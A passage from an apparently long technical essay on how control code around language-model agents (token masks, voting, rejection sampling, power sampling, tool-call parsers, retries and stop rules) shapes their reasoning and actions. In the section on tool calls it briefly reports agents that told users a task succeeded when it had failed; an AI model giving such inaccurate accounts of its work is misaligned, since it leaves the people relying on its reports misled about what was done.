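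In the most extreme case, reported by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.4 nano had to write its mathematics in XML, another data format. Its accuracy fell by 2.7 points when the prompt asked for XML and by 59.4 points on average when a mask enforced it. The network filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of calculating. The older GPT-5 nano had no such trouble with the same prompt and mask. Lee and colleagues suspect that training on JSON hadn't carried over to other formats.

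Bans on reflection words fall between these cases. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) blocks words such as "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" while a network reasons, to stop it from checking the same result repeatedly. *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes a ban that, when a forbidden word takes several tokens, blocks only the last one, after the others are already in the text. The network then has to continue from the fragment, just as it had to continue from "run" when run_build was unavailable.

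These words feed later steps, but blocking them doesn't always change what follows. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suppressed "wait" only where the network gave it a low probability, which shortened the outputs without hurting performance. Where a check was needed, other words could still introduce it. If "But let me check the page offset" replaces "Wait, let me check the page offset", the mask has censored a word without changing the thought.

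One possible reason is that the mask acts only after the forward pass, so a plan already active inside the network, like the one for "rabbit", can persist when the mask blocks a word.

A mask can therefore change the reasoning only if the text it constrains feeds later steps, and even then it may not. An engineer can test for a change by resampling from the same point with and without the mask. If the check of the page offset appears equally often in both sets of samples, the mask has only changed the wording.

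### A form with fixed boxes

Even if a mask changes the reasoning, it may still be an outside constraint, like a box on a form. A person who has to explain an accident in a box two lines high may leave out a step and reach a worse conclusion, but we wouldn't call the box part of her thinking.

Some forms, though, reduce the reasoning needed to fill them in. People don't have to plan the calculation when a tax form includes the instruction to subtract line 11 from line 10. Similarly, a mask that requires four letters for four names removes the network's need to keep count and can prevent it from stopping after three.

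In the cup puzzle, a mask could look up each new order in the table of 1,200 entries and forbid every other order. The agent would then answer correctly with any network, because the mask would be tracking the cups. Nguyen and colleagues also forced some networks to begin with "Let's think step by step", which generally helped but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on competition mathematics by 6.6 points. A mask that allows only one token at each step has in effect written the phrase.

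The Kullback–Leibler divergence of the masked distribution from the original, −log₂ Z, measures how much a mask intervenes at one step. Forbidding edit_file gives −log₂ 0.85 ≈ 0.23 bits, and forbidding "_build" gives −log₂ 0.01 ≈ 6.6 bits. But a large divergence doesn't make a mask part of the reasoning, since forcing a closing bracket can produce an equally large one and contributes nothing to the answer.

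A more informative test is to change the problem and see whether the mask allows different tokens. The cup mask would allow different orders for a different list of swaps, so it is part of the mechanism that solves the puzzle. The letter-counting mask changes a little, from four letters to eight if there are eight names. The XML mask allows the same tokens for every mathematics problem, so it is best described as an outside constraint, even though it affected GPT-5.4 nano's reasoning more than almost any other piece of control code could.

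Counting the sampler as part of the reasoning doesn't require counting the mask too, even though the two run together in the selection step. The chain needs a sampler to continue, but it would continue without the mask. Whether the mask counts therefore depends on what it contributes.

By this standard, the rule against editing unread files does more than constrain the format of the agent's output. It allows edit_file only after the agent has read the file, a check that a careful programmer would make herself. Because the rule acts where a chain of reasoning ends in a tool call, it is a better candidate for a working part of the whole repair than of any single chain.

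## Search, voting and rejection over many lines of reasoning

Some control code has the network produce many lines of reasoning about the same problem, then keeps one, combines several or discards most of them. This can greatly improve accuracy without changing the network, and it resembles weighing options more closely than sampling or token masking does.

### Counting votes

The simplest method is majority voting. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced it under the name self-consistency. It has three steps:

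1. A prompt leads the network to write out its reasoning before it answers.
2. The code generates many outputs from the same prompt, using random draws.
3. The code extracts the final answer from each output and returns the most common one.

PaLM-540B, a large Google language model of its time, solved 56.5% of the school arithmetic problems in GSM8K with a single greedy output per question and 74.4% with 40 outputs per question.

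Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt independently has a 0.60 chance of being right. The majority of five votes is right if at least three attempts are:

10 · 0.6³ · 0.4² + 5 · 0.6⁴ · 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each attempt has a 0.40 chance of being right, the same calculation gives the vote a 0.32 chance. Voting makes the network's more probable answer even more probable, whether or not it is right.

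When there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that voting can succeed even at an accuracy of 0.30 if the wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. With seven wrong answers at 0.10 each, the right answer gets about 12 of 40 votes and each wrong answer gets about four. But if one wrong answer has a probability of 0.40, it will usually win.

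Average accuracy can also mislead. If an agent always gets the same 60% of questions right and always gives the same wrong answers to the rest, its average is 0.60 and voting changes nothing. *Assigning semantic meaning to probabilistic programs*, a blog post on the reliability of agents, summarises the loss with an effective number of attempts,

K_eff = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

where K is the number of attempts and ρ the correlation between their successes. With ρ = 0.2, 20 attempts are worth about 4.2 independent ones, and no number of attempts is worth more than five.

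*Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) describes voting as a way to estimate the network's own distribution over answers. As the number of samples grew, the winner matched the network's most probable answer nearly every time. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, turn this into a formula. They add up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that end in answer a, call the total m(a), and sample answers from

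p_α(a) = m(a)^α / Σ_b m(b)^α

As α grows, only the most probable answer remains, the same answer that unlimited voting would return. At α = 2, a probability of 0.60 becomes 0.36/0.52 ≈ 0.69, so squaring has nearly the same effect as five votes.

Majority voting is hard to apply to programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. Arzhantsev and colleagues therefore generate several lines of reasoning and then write a single answer, favouring tokens that are probable after all of them. Suppose "<" has a probability of 0.6 and "<=" has 0.4 after one line of reasoning, and they have 0.3 and 0.7 after another. The products are 0.18 for "<" and 0.28 for "<=", so the sampling code picks "<=" with a probability of 0.28/0.46 ≈ 0.61. In their tests, this method gave the best results on programming and came close to majority voting on mathematics.

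### Scorers and checkers

Best-of-n generates n outputs, has a scorer rate each one and returns the highest-rated one. The scorer can be another network, a hand-written rule or the original network's own probabilities. In rejection sampling, a checker only passes or fails each output, and the code discards failures and samples again.

For the web-shop agent, the project's tests could serve as the checker. If each patch independently has a 0.10 chance of being right and the checker never errs, the chance that 20 attempts include a right one is

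1 − (1 − 0.10)^20 ≈ 0.88

Researchers call this quantity pass@k, where k is the number of attempts.

Real checkers make mistakes. Suppose 10% of patches are correct, and the tests pass 95% of correct patches and 10% of incorrect ones. Then 9.5% of all patches are correct and pass, while 9% are incorrect and pass, so the first patch to pass has only about a 51% chance of being correct. More attempts make it more likely that some patch passes, but they don't make the first patch to pass more likely to be correct.

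*Assigning semantic meaning to probabilistic programs* therefore treats a judge as a measuring instrument with known error rates. In this example, 18.5% of patches pass. An engineer who knows both error rates can recover the true success rate:

(0.185 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.10

### Searching unfinished reasoning

Tree search selects among lines of reasoning before they are complete. Tree of Thoughts (Yao et al., 2023) is an early and well-known version. Its code has the network propose several next steps, scores each partial line, extends the most promising ones and may return to an earlier point when a line fails.

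A good score for a partial line estimates where it can still lead. *Approximate sampling and inference in LLMs*, a companion post on the same blog, gives the ideal score for a partial text s as

Z(s) = Σ_τ π(τ | s) Φ(τ)

Here τ runs over all complete continuations of s, π is the probability that the agent produces τ, and Φ is the weight the checker gives τ. If the checker only passes or fails each continuation, Z(s) is the probability that the agent's continuation of s will pass.

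Suppose 60% of continuations end in a passing patch when the agent blames the web-shop bug on the page offset, and 5% do when it blames a duplicate product in the data. The search should extend the first diagnosis even if the second is better written. But real scores are only estimates of these rates, and code that cuts branches early based on a poor estimate may lose the only good branch. The post recommends selecting leniently at first and more strictly later.

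Voting takes place after every chain of reasoning has finished, so it can be a working part only of the longer process that turns many chains into one answer. Tree search, like the sampler, acts inside a chain, because it determines which unfinished chains continue and from where.

### Amplifying a leaning or adding information

Voting raised 0.60 to 0.68 and the perfect checker raised 0.10 to 0.88, but the two improvements have different sources. If the shop's owner changes the catalogue rules so that a different patch is right, and a developer updates the tests while the network's input stays the same, the network produces the same 20 patches as before. The vote then picks the same winner, but the checker passes a different patch.

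A vote uses only the network's outputs, so it amplifies the answers the network already tends to give. A checker tests those answers against the problem itself, which adds information the network may not have. A scorer can do either. It may add information if it is another network trained on different material, but not if it uses only the original network's own probabilities.

Like grammar-aligned decoding, rejection keeps the network's relative preferences among the acceptable outputs. Karan, Chen and Du (2026) prove in *Finetuning with Sampling* that no distribution containing only acceptable outputs is closer to the network's original distribution than the one rejection produces. A checker that passes one output in ten changes the distribution by about 3.3 bits, by the same measure used for a token mask.

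Rejection can't find an answer that the network never generates. Karan and colleagues address this in training by starting from an expert's solution. Their code has the network rewrite parts of it, keeps only versions that preserve the relevant content, and favours those to which the network assigns higher probability. They then train the network on the rewritten solutions. The expert supplies the missing information, and the sampling puts it into a form that the network learns from more easily.

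### Reasoning with Sampling

Changing only the sampling procedure can improve reasoning considerably, even without a checker. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this on three small networks, two of which had been through pretraining but not reinforcement learning. Their procedure aims to sample complete texts x from the power distribution

P_α(x) = p(x)^α / Σ_y p(y)^α

where p(x) is the network's probability for the whole text. They mostly used α = 4.

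The power distribution sharpens the probabilities of whole texts, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens each token's distribution separately. Suppose opening A leads to a single text with a probability of 0.40, and opening B leads to three texts with a probability of 0.20 each. Under the power distribution with α = 4, the openings have weights of 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so A is chosen 84% of the time. At a temperature of 1/4, the weights are 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so A is chosen only 16% of the time. The power distribution favours an opening that leads to one very probable text over one that leads to several less probable ones.

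Nobody can compute the sum over all texts, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution:

1. The network extends the text by a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The code picks a random position in the text so far, and the network writes a new version from there.
3. The code accepts or rejects the new version.
4. After ten such attempts, the code moves on to the next block.

If x is the current text and x′ the proposed one, the chance of acceptance is

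min(1, [p(x′)^α q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α q(x′ | x)])

where q(x′ | x) is the chance of proposing x′ from x. The rule resembles the one in speculative decoding, but its purpose is to change the network's distribution instead of preserving it.

The table shows accuracy on MATH-500, programming problems (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). GRPO is the reinforcement-learning method used to train R1-Zero, applied here to mathematics problems.

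| Network and method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Same, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Same, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Same, after GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, ordinary sampling | 40.0% | 21.3% | 27.3% |
| Same, low temperature | 47.8% | 58.5% | 29.3% |
| Same, power sampling | 50.8% | 73.2% | 36.4% |
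| Same, after GRPO | 40.6% | 13.4% | 35.9% |

Low temperature is the most informative baseline because it shows the results without the acceptance rule. If the code accepted every proposal, it would produce ordinary low-temperature text. For the Qwen network on MATH-500, lowering the temperature accounts for 19.4 of the 25.2 points gained, and the acceptance rule accounts for the other 5.8. Power sampling also beats GRPO by a wide margin on programming with the Phi network, but that comparison is not very informative, because GRPO training had made this network worse. On MATH-500, power sampling generates almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

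### What the follow-ups found

Several later methods aim to sample from the same distribution faster. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, show that this is equivalent to low-temperature sampling with each candidate token weighted by an extra factor that depends on how probable the texts after it are. They estimate the factor by generating some continuations, much as a tree search looks ahead, and report a speed-up of more than ten times. *Power-SMC* (2026) extends many texts in parallel, discards those with low weights and copies the others, for a speed-up of up to 17.6 times.

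Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argue in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) that none of these procedures reaches its target with a realistic amount of computing. When they ran Power-SMC with 64 texts, all the final texts came from only six openings. A much simpler method, which keeps the four most probable of 16 texts every 64 tokens and copies them, did about as well. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, it scored 70.0%, against 70.6% for Power-SMC and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

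Talwar and colleagues also trained networks to match the power distribution more closely. After this training, the Qwen2.5-7B base network produced texts too short to be useful, because short texts tend to have higher probabilities. So the earlier procedures may work partly because they match the power distribution less closely. Selecting texts to which the network already assigns high probability helps, up to a point.

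Sharpening can also interfere with voting. In the example with openings A and B, suppose the three texts from B reach the right answer and the single text from A reaches a wrong one. A vote over many ordinary samples would choose the right answer, which has a total probability of 0.60, but power sampling would usually produce the wrong one. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (Yang, Sun and Ma, 2026) found that adding power sampling to voting lowered scores in seven of nine combinations of network and benchmark, by up to 18.5 points.

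This happened even though power sampling tended to make individual attempts more accurate. For instance, the right answer might go from 35% of attempts to 45%, while the most common wrong answer goes from 30% to 55% as less common answers disappear. A single attempt is then more likely to be right, but a vote over many attempts is more likely to pick the wrong answer.

### Where the ability lies

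Karan and Du conclude that base networks reason better than ordinary sampling reveals. The information does come from the network, since their procedure, power sampling, changes no parameters and uses no checker. If it finds more correct solutions, the network must already have given those solutions relatively high probabilities.

But the acceptance rule, not the network, compares whole texts, and the agent solves fewer problems without it. The network therefore has the ability to give good solutions high probabilities, but the ability to produce them more reliably belongs to the network and the procedure together, like the ability to act as a fair coin in Simmons's example.

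Training can move this second ability into the weights. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained a network on its own outputs, weighted according to the power distribution, without using any reference answers. On 250 MATH-500 problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 66.8% with one output and 79.2% with a sampler that used 16 candidates. After training, a single output gave 94% of that gain. The two agents perform almost equally well, but search is a working part of the agent that uses 16 candidates and only part of the training history of the other.

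Two findings limit how far we can generalise from this. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves under many kinds of training, including rewards unrelated to correctness, so they repeated their experiment on other families of networks. In 2022, Wang and colleagues found that PaLM-540B gave right and wrong solutions similar probabilities after adjustment for length. The network therefore gave the sampler no useful ranking to exploit, and weighting votes by these probabilities gave 74.1% on GSM8K, no better than counting them equally.

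Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning also just brings out existing abilities. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) cites work in which the base network overtakes the trained one when both get many attempts, as we would expect if training only sharpened the base network's distribution. It also cites work in which networks trained for longer keep their lead. Power sampling's success shows that sharpening can produce large gains, but not that all gains from training come from sharpening.

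### The whole agent as one random process

*Assigning semantic meaning to probabilistic programs* treats the entire orchestrating program as the unit of analysis. A run leaves a trace τ, which records everything the network, tools and code did. The program aims at a distribution over traces,

P(τ | x) ∝ π(τ | x) Φ(τ, x)

where x is the task, π is the probability that the agent produces the trace, and Φ is the weight that a checker or scorer gives it. For rejection, Φ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. For power sampling, it is π raised to the power α − 1.

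This makes it easier to locate faults. If right answers almost never occur under π, the agent needs a better network or better context. If they occur but Φ doesn't favour them, it needs a better checker. However, the formula doesn't identify which parts of a system carry out the reasoning. It applies equally to an agent that reasons about a bug and to a program that generates random passwords until one is accepted.

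The companion post also describes training and search as two ways to reach the same distribution. It adds that if the judge makes mistakes, the target is what the judge favours, which may differ from the truth.

### Is this deliberation?

Deliberation involves comparing options and being moved by reasons for or against them. Someone choosing a flat does both if they take the third because the first is damp and the second is far from work, and neither if they draw lots.

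Keshet would deny that selecting an answer by frequency or score qualifies, and the vote count supports his view most clearly. If an engineer replaced the reasoning in all 40 outputs with nonsense but kept the final answers, the same answer would win. The reasoning may have influenced each answer, but the vote count doesn't use it to choose between them.

A defender can reply that no single part of a deliberating system needs to understand the comparison. The flat hunter might give each flat a mark out of ten and take the highest. Picking the largest of three numbers requires no understanding, but it can still be the last step of her deliberation, because the marks reflect her reasons. Similarly, a network could read each candidate patch and rate its reasoning, and a line of code could return the highest-rated one. The comparison would then take place across several forward passes and some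 code.

This reply is convincing when the scores respond to reasons. Power sampling is a less clear case. Its rule compares the probabilities of two versions of a text, and changing an argument usually changes the probability. But a text may also have a high probability because it is short or because it makes a bad argument that is common in the training data.

A network that reads all its candidates in one context comes closer to deliberating, because one candidate can affect how the network assesses another. If one patch's explanation mentions that the catalogue counts pages from zero, the network may detect that another patch doesn't account for this. Similarly, jurors deliberate as a group when they discuss the evidence, but not when they vote in separate rooms without ever meeting, however carefully each has thought.

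An engineer can test whether reading the candidates affects the network's choice by removing the crucial argument from one candidate while keeping its answer. If the network still always picks the most frequent answer, it may only be counting. If its choice changes, it meets the ordinary criteria much better than a vote count does. That still wouldn't satisfy Keshet, who also requires commitment.

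*Approximate sampling and inference in LLMs* avoids the question by denying that such a program uses a faculty of "reasoning" at all. It says the program only approximates a sum over possible continuations. That description may be accurate, but such a computation could still amount to deliberation if its weights reflected reasons.

### Crediting the wrong part

Suppose a thief tries random four-digit codes on a lock. Each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance, so 20,000 attempts open the lock about 86% of the time. This doesn't show that the thief knew the code, because the lock checked each guess. An agent that solves 88% of problems in 20 attempts with a perfect checker is similar, though its guesses are far better than random. Its score doesn't show that the network can tell a correct patch from an incorrect one.

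The opposite mistake is to attribute information stored in the network to the code. Karan and Du's acceptance rule encodes no knowledge of how to prove theorems, so it can't be the source of a correct proof.

Forty identical answers from one network may all repeat the same misunderstanding, so it is easy to mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. A transcript can also mislead if it contains only the winning attempt. The reader sees a confident diagnosis followed by a working patch, but not the 19 discarded attempts or the test that selected this one.

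An engineer can measure what the selecting code contributes by replacing it with a random choice among the same candidates. Success falls from 88% to 10% when the random choice replaces the perfect checker, and from 68% to 60% when it replaces the five votes. These differences apply to this particular network. They don't show how much of the success is due to the network and how much to the code, because even a perfect checker would score zero if none of the candidates were right.

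## Tool calls, retries and stop rules: where deciding ends and acting begins

After the selecting code picks one patch out of 20, the catalogue file is still unchanged. The patch is only text until other code reads and applies it, and that code can lose or alter what the network wrote. More code determines whether the agent retries after a failure and when it stops.

### From a line of text to a changed file

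Suppose the network has found the web-shop bug. The shop counts pages from zero, and line 42 of the catalogue code computes where a page starts as `page * (size + 1)`, which puts the second page one product too late. The network writes this call:

`{"tool": "edit_file", "path": "catalogue.py", "line": 42, "new": "start = page * size"}`

Six steps turn the call into an effect:

1. The server's code looks for a marker that opens a tool call and separates the call from the rest of the output.
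2. A parser extracts the tool's name and arguments.
3. A validator compares the arguments with the tool's schema, which lists the required fields and their types. Here the line must be a whole number.
4. A permission check allows the edit, refuses it or asks the developer.
5. The tool runner replaces line 42.
6. The loop adds the result, such as "1 line changed", to the context.

The network doesn't run again until all six steps are over.

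The first step matters because a network generates its reasoning and its commands in the same way. If its reasoning includes "I could use edit_file on line 42", no file changes. Text functions as a command only when it contains the marker and there is code that looks for it.

### One call, three parsers

Now suppose the network adds a stray comma before the closing bracket, which the JSON format doesn't allow.

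- A strict parser rejects the call. The loop returns an error, and the network writes the call again without the comma.
- A repairing parser drops the comma, and the edit goes ahead without the network learning of its mistake. *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) describes a method of this kind, which uses the tool's schema to correct faulty output.
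- A badly written parser ignores the comma but cuts every value off at its first space. Line 42 now contains only the word `start`, and the catalogue stops working.

The network produces the same output through the same reasoning in all three cases, so the agent makes the same decision each time, which is to correct line 42. The correction goes through late in one case, at once in another and not at all in the third.

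A parser that repairs calls can also supply part of the decision. It would have done so if the call had left out the line number and the parser had filled in 42 because the last error message mentioned that line. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026), which tests language models in a game between hiders and seekers, includes cases where the code only delivered the network's decision and one where the code made the decision. The parser repaired a faulty output only if the text contained exactly one complete move, which happened in 24 of 5,000 decisions by the network Qwen3.6. In a run with a Gemma network, one output broke off early and the code picked a move at random. Because the network had no part in choosing that move, the study treats the resulting score as a score of the deployed system and not of the network's moves alone.

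### Trying without moving

Philosophers of action disagree about where a person's action ends. Donald Davidson argued that one action can have many descriptions. Someone who flips a switch also lights a room and may alert a burglar, but she has done one thing, intentional under the first two descriptions but not the third. In "Agency" (1971), he concluded that people never do more than move their bodies, and that the rest is up to nature. By this standard, an agent whose parser cuts off values did break the catalogue, though not intentionally.

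In *Actions* (1980), Jennifer Hornsby holds that every action is an event of trying, which happens inside the body and causes it to move. On her view, the movement of the finger is an effect of the action.

People who try and fail to move give this view some support. In 1890, William James described a patient who had no feeling in one arm. If the patient closed his eyes and tried to put that hand on his head while someone held the arm down, he was surprised to open his eyes and find that the hand hadn't moved. Similarly, someone who doesn't know her arm has become paralysed can decide to raise it and try. Her decision and her attempt are both complete, even though the arm stays where it is.

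Wang and Sang (2026) found a similar problem in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*. They gave five networks from the Qwen2.5-Coder family programming problems and a tool for running tests, but the server's parser expected tool calls in a different format from the one the networks used. The server reported no tool calls from any of them. A classifier detected apparent tool calls in 80 of 100 outputs from the largest network, and about nine in ten of the classifier's detections were correct.

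The server's report looks the same for such an agent as for one that never tried, but searching the raw text can distinguish them. *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which examines networks under masks that enforce a format, checked both the report and the raw text for over 200 queries and found no calls in either, so those networks hadn't tried.

In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked 13 networks to save a change to a project with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but the command changed as it passed through a Windows command line. The intended message arrived in one of 39 runs. In 19 runs the agent reported success although the task had failed, much like James's patient, who thought his arm had moved.

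The comparison is weak because agents have no obvious body. If the parser and tool runner are the agent's nerves and muscles, then on Davidson's view the action extends to the edit. If they are more like the wiring between a switch and a lamp, the action ends when the network and sampler have produced the call. Hornsby's view is easier to apply because an attempt can be complete regardless of what carries it further.

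### Four places to draw the line

The decision to edit line 42 could end at any of four points.

| Where the decision ends | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled token that names the tool | It often settles most of what follows | The arguments don't exist yet, and the network may never finish the call |
| The completed call | It stays the same if someone changes the parser | Badly broken text may have no definite meaning |
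| The accepted parse | Here the text starts to work as a command | A software update could change what the agent decided |
| The effect | This is what the developer cares about | Failed decisions disappear, and luck changes what the agent decided |

Hydari and Iqbal in effect use the third boundary when they define the agent's action as Parse(Y), whatever the parser returns. That is convenient for tracing a run, but as a definition of the agent's decisions it would oddly include the random move in *Beyond Successful Play* and exclude the calls that Wang and Sang's server missed.

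Yang and colleagues use the second. They take the intended action to be what the completed call means under the tool's contract, which is the description of the tool that the network received. A command with the wrong syntax for its shell is therefore the network's error even if it arrives unchanged, while a correct command that arrives garbled is a delivery fault. The completed call is the best general answer because it separates these two kinds of failure, which need different repairs. If the text is so broken that a reader who knows the contract couldn't tell what action it specifies, the agent hasn't yet decided anything definite.

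Some calls are harder to classify as deciding or acting. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares ordinary JSON calls with short Python scripts that call the tools. If the network writes a script that runs the tests and edits the file only if they fail, it has made a conditional decision, which the Python interpreter carries out, even though the test results determine whether the edit happens. Similarly, a person who asks a neighbour to water the plants unless it rains has made her decision, even though the weather determines what the neighbour does.

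Acting can require more than deciding. If an agent issues a complete call to delete a file but a permission check blocks it, the agent has decided to delete the file but hasn't deleted it, just as a person hasn't hit anyone if a friend catches her arm. So we can identify what an agent decided by its completed call, and what it did by the call's effect. The parser then runs after the chain of reasoning that produced the call has finished, so it can be part of the completed task but not of that chain.

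### What the same weights do on different servers

Moonshot AI, which develops the open Kimi models, tests whether other companies' servers run them properly. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running about 4,000 of Moonshot's test requests with the September 2025 version of Kimi K2. The first attempt on vLLM produced 218 valid tool calls, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's own service.

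Two of the three faults were in the prompt. vLLM left out the marker that starts the network's reply, so the network often continued the conversation in plain text. vLLM also changed the form of empty messages, which put stray brackets into the context. The third fault was in the parser. Kimi K2 should label a call in a form such as `functions.search:2`. When it wrote only `search:2`, the parser failed and discarded an otherwise valid call.

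Only the third fault involved a decision that the server failed to carry out. The missing marker, which caused most of the failures, changed the network's input, so the network usually hadn't decided to call a tool. After repairs, vLLM produced about 1,000 valid calls (the post gives both 1,007 and 971). Over 300 calls still failed, some because the network called tools that the request didn't offer. A mask prevents this on Moonshot's service.

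A high rate of valid calls doesn't guarantee that a server preserves the network's decisions. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* lists these results for Kimi K2 Thinking on 15 November 2025:

| Server | Tool calls | Valid | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 1,958 | 1,958 | 100% |
| Fireworks | 1,703 | 1,703 | 100% |
| SGLang | 1,874 | 1,790 | 95.5% |
| vLLM | 2,128 | 1,856 | 87.2% |

vLLM returned more valid calls than Fireworks did, but also 272 invalid ones. Fireworks matched Moonshot's perfect share with 13% fewer calls. The check therefore has a second measure, which EvalScope's *k2 verifier* describes as an F1 score for the decision to call a tool. It treats the choices of Moonshot's service as the right answers and counts both missing and extra calls as errors. Because the test draws tokens at a temperature of 1, two runs on one server would also disagree sometimes.

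The sampler also contributes to such differences. *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, which Moonshot AI published when it released Kimi K2.6 in 2026, attributed a significant portion of the odd benchmark scores users had reported for an earlier model to wrong sampler settings. Moonshot's service now enforces a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons before answering.

Wang and Sang isolated the parser more carefully, using part of *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, a benchmark that tests whether networks call the right functions correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 0.00 with the prompt template and parser suggested in the documentation for the wider Qwen2.5 family. The same weights scored 0.96 with a template and parser made for this network. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of 200 calls, while replacing both recovered 196. Neither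 fault alone can explain the failure, because the template specifies how the network should mark a call and the parser detects that mark.

They also trained the network by reinforcement learning for 150 steps with the wrong parser and again with the right one. Over the whole training, 10 calls were executed with the wrong parser and 16,844 with the right one. Yet when both trained networks attempted the same 542 programming problems, the one trained with the wrong parser solved 430 and the other 427. The parser greatly changed what the network experienced in training without visibly affecting its success, though this was a single short experiment and a longer one might find a benefit.

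The format of the call also affects accuracy. *Natural Language Tools* (2025) reports a rise from 69.1% to 87.5% when networks named their tools in ordinary language instead of a structured format. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that the graders of BFCL and three other tool benchmarks disagreed with human experts on 92 of 496 tasks. Grading errors might therefore explain some smaller differences in scores, but a jump from 0.00 to 0.96 is far too large to be explained this way.

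Calls can also change after the parser has accepted them. Yang and colleagues examined 47,828 commands from ordinary work with Claude Code and Codex on Windows. About 2.5% changed between the agent and the program meant to run them. The share was 12.0% among Claude Code's Bash commands that contained program code, escape sequences or long text. One frequent change merged pairs of backslashes, and in 81% of these cases the wrong command ran without any error message. On Linux, over 160,000 Codex commands all arrived as written.

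Such faults don't show up in transcripts, which contain the call and its result but not what each program in between received. Human annotators attributed 56 of 102 sampled failures to the software between the network and the program. A language model that judged the same failures from the transcripts attributed 97 to the network.

### Sending the request again or returning the error

To retry, an agent's code can either send the same request again or add the error to the context and let the network respond to it.

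If the code resends the same request, the network starts from the same probabilities, and only the random draws differ. Resending works well for occasional errors. If 90% of outputs contain a valid call, at least one of three attempts will be valid 99.9% of the time. But if the network usually gets the schema wrong and writes a valid call only 2% of the time, three attempts will produce one about 6% of the time. With a greedy sampler, resending repeats the mistake.

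An error returned by a tool call changes the probabilities of the network's next outputs. If the error message reports a missing line number, the network can add one. An engineer can test whether the network uses the message by replacing it with another, such as "no such file", and checking whether the next call changes to match. If it does, the failure is a reason for the next decision, and this completes a reasoning loop. Macedo applies a similar criterion to the larger loops that engineers write around whole agents. He considers these loops justified only if the result of one turn changes the next action.

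Plain resending fails this test because the network never receives the message. Whether it contributes to reasoning in some other way depends on the check that triggers it. When a server is overloaded, resending only delivers the request. Fireworks' *The Benchmark Gap* describes an overload in which the server returned empty replies marked as successful, so its customers' software never resent the requests. Resending a request until a patch passes the tests is rejection sampling. The tests then help select the answer, so the retry is part of a search, even though no attempt uses information from the one before.

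*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes an intermediate arrangement, which validates each call before running it and passes a report of any errors to a separate repair step. This keeps the errors out of the main context, where they could mislead later reasoning. The repair loop covers only a single call, and the main chain continues as if the first version of that call had been right.

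*ContractRL* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using an error report to correct a tool call. Rewriting the whole call succeeded 91.5% of the time and took 137 tokens on average. Correcting it in small steps succeeded 93.6% of the time and took 34 tokens. Both methods received the same feedback, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the report itself helps.

Feedback can also mislead an agent. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues studied, 426 commands failed with a parse error. Of these, 306 had been correct when the network wrote them, but the error messages still referred to the agent's own text. Agents recovered from 162 of the 306 failures by trying again, gave up on 30 after further attempts and didn't retry the other 114. In a separate test, a Windows command line broke a valid command because a file name contained an ampersand. The reasoning loop was closed,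 but the error report fed into it was false, so the networks began revising the valid command.

### Who ends the deliberation

A chain of reasoning usually stops when the sampler returns an end token. The network makes that token probable when the work looks finished, so normally the network mostly determines when its reasoning stops.

Sampling can also end the model's turn by accident. Fireworks reports that Kimi K2.5 occasionally produced an end token in the middle of a thought, so about one request in 100 never reached its tool call. A tiny error in the probabilities could cause this. If the end token has a one in 100,000 chance at every step, a thought of 1,000 tokens has about a 1% chance of stopping early. Fireworks now blocks the end token during the thinking phase, so the network has to move on to its tool call before it can stop.

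A step limit, by contrast, counts rounds regardless of what happened in them. When it stops the web-shop agent after 50 rounds, nobody has judged that the repair is finished or hopeless. Macedo therefore recommends that engineers use a separate name for each kind of ending: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted. An exhausted budget should never count as success. Of the 50 published loops he examined, 74% named their endings in a similar way.

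Other stop rules depend on how the work is going. A loop that ends once the tests pass applies the same check a programmer would make before stopping work, and a rule that ends the loop after several rounds without progress applies a cruder one. Like the retry rule, both trigger at a different point if the task changes.

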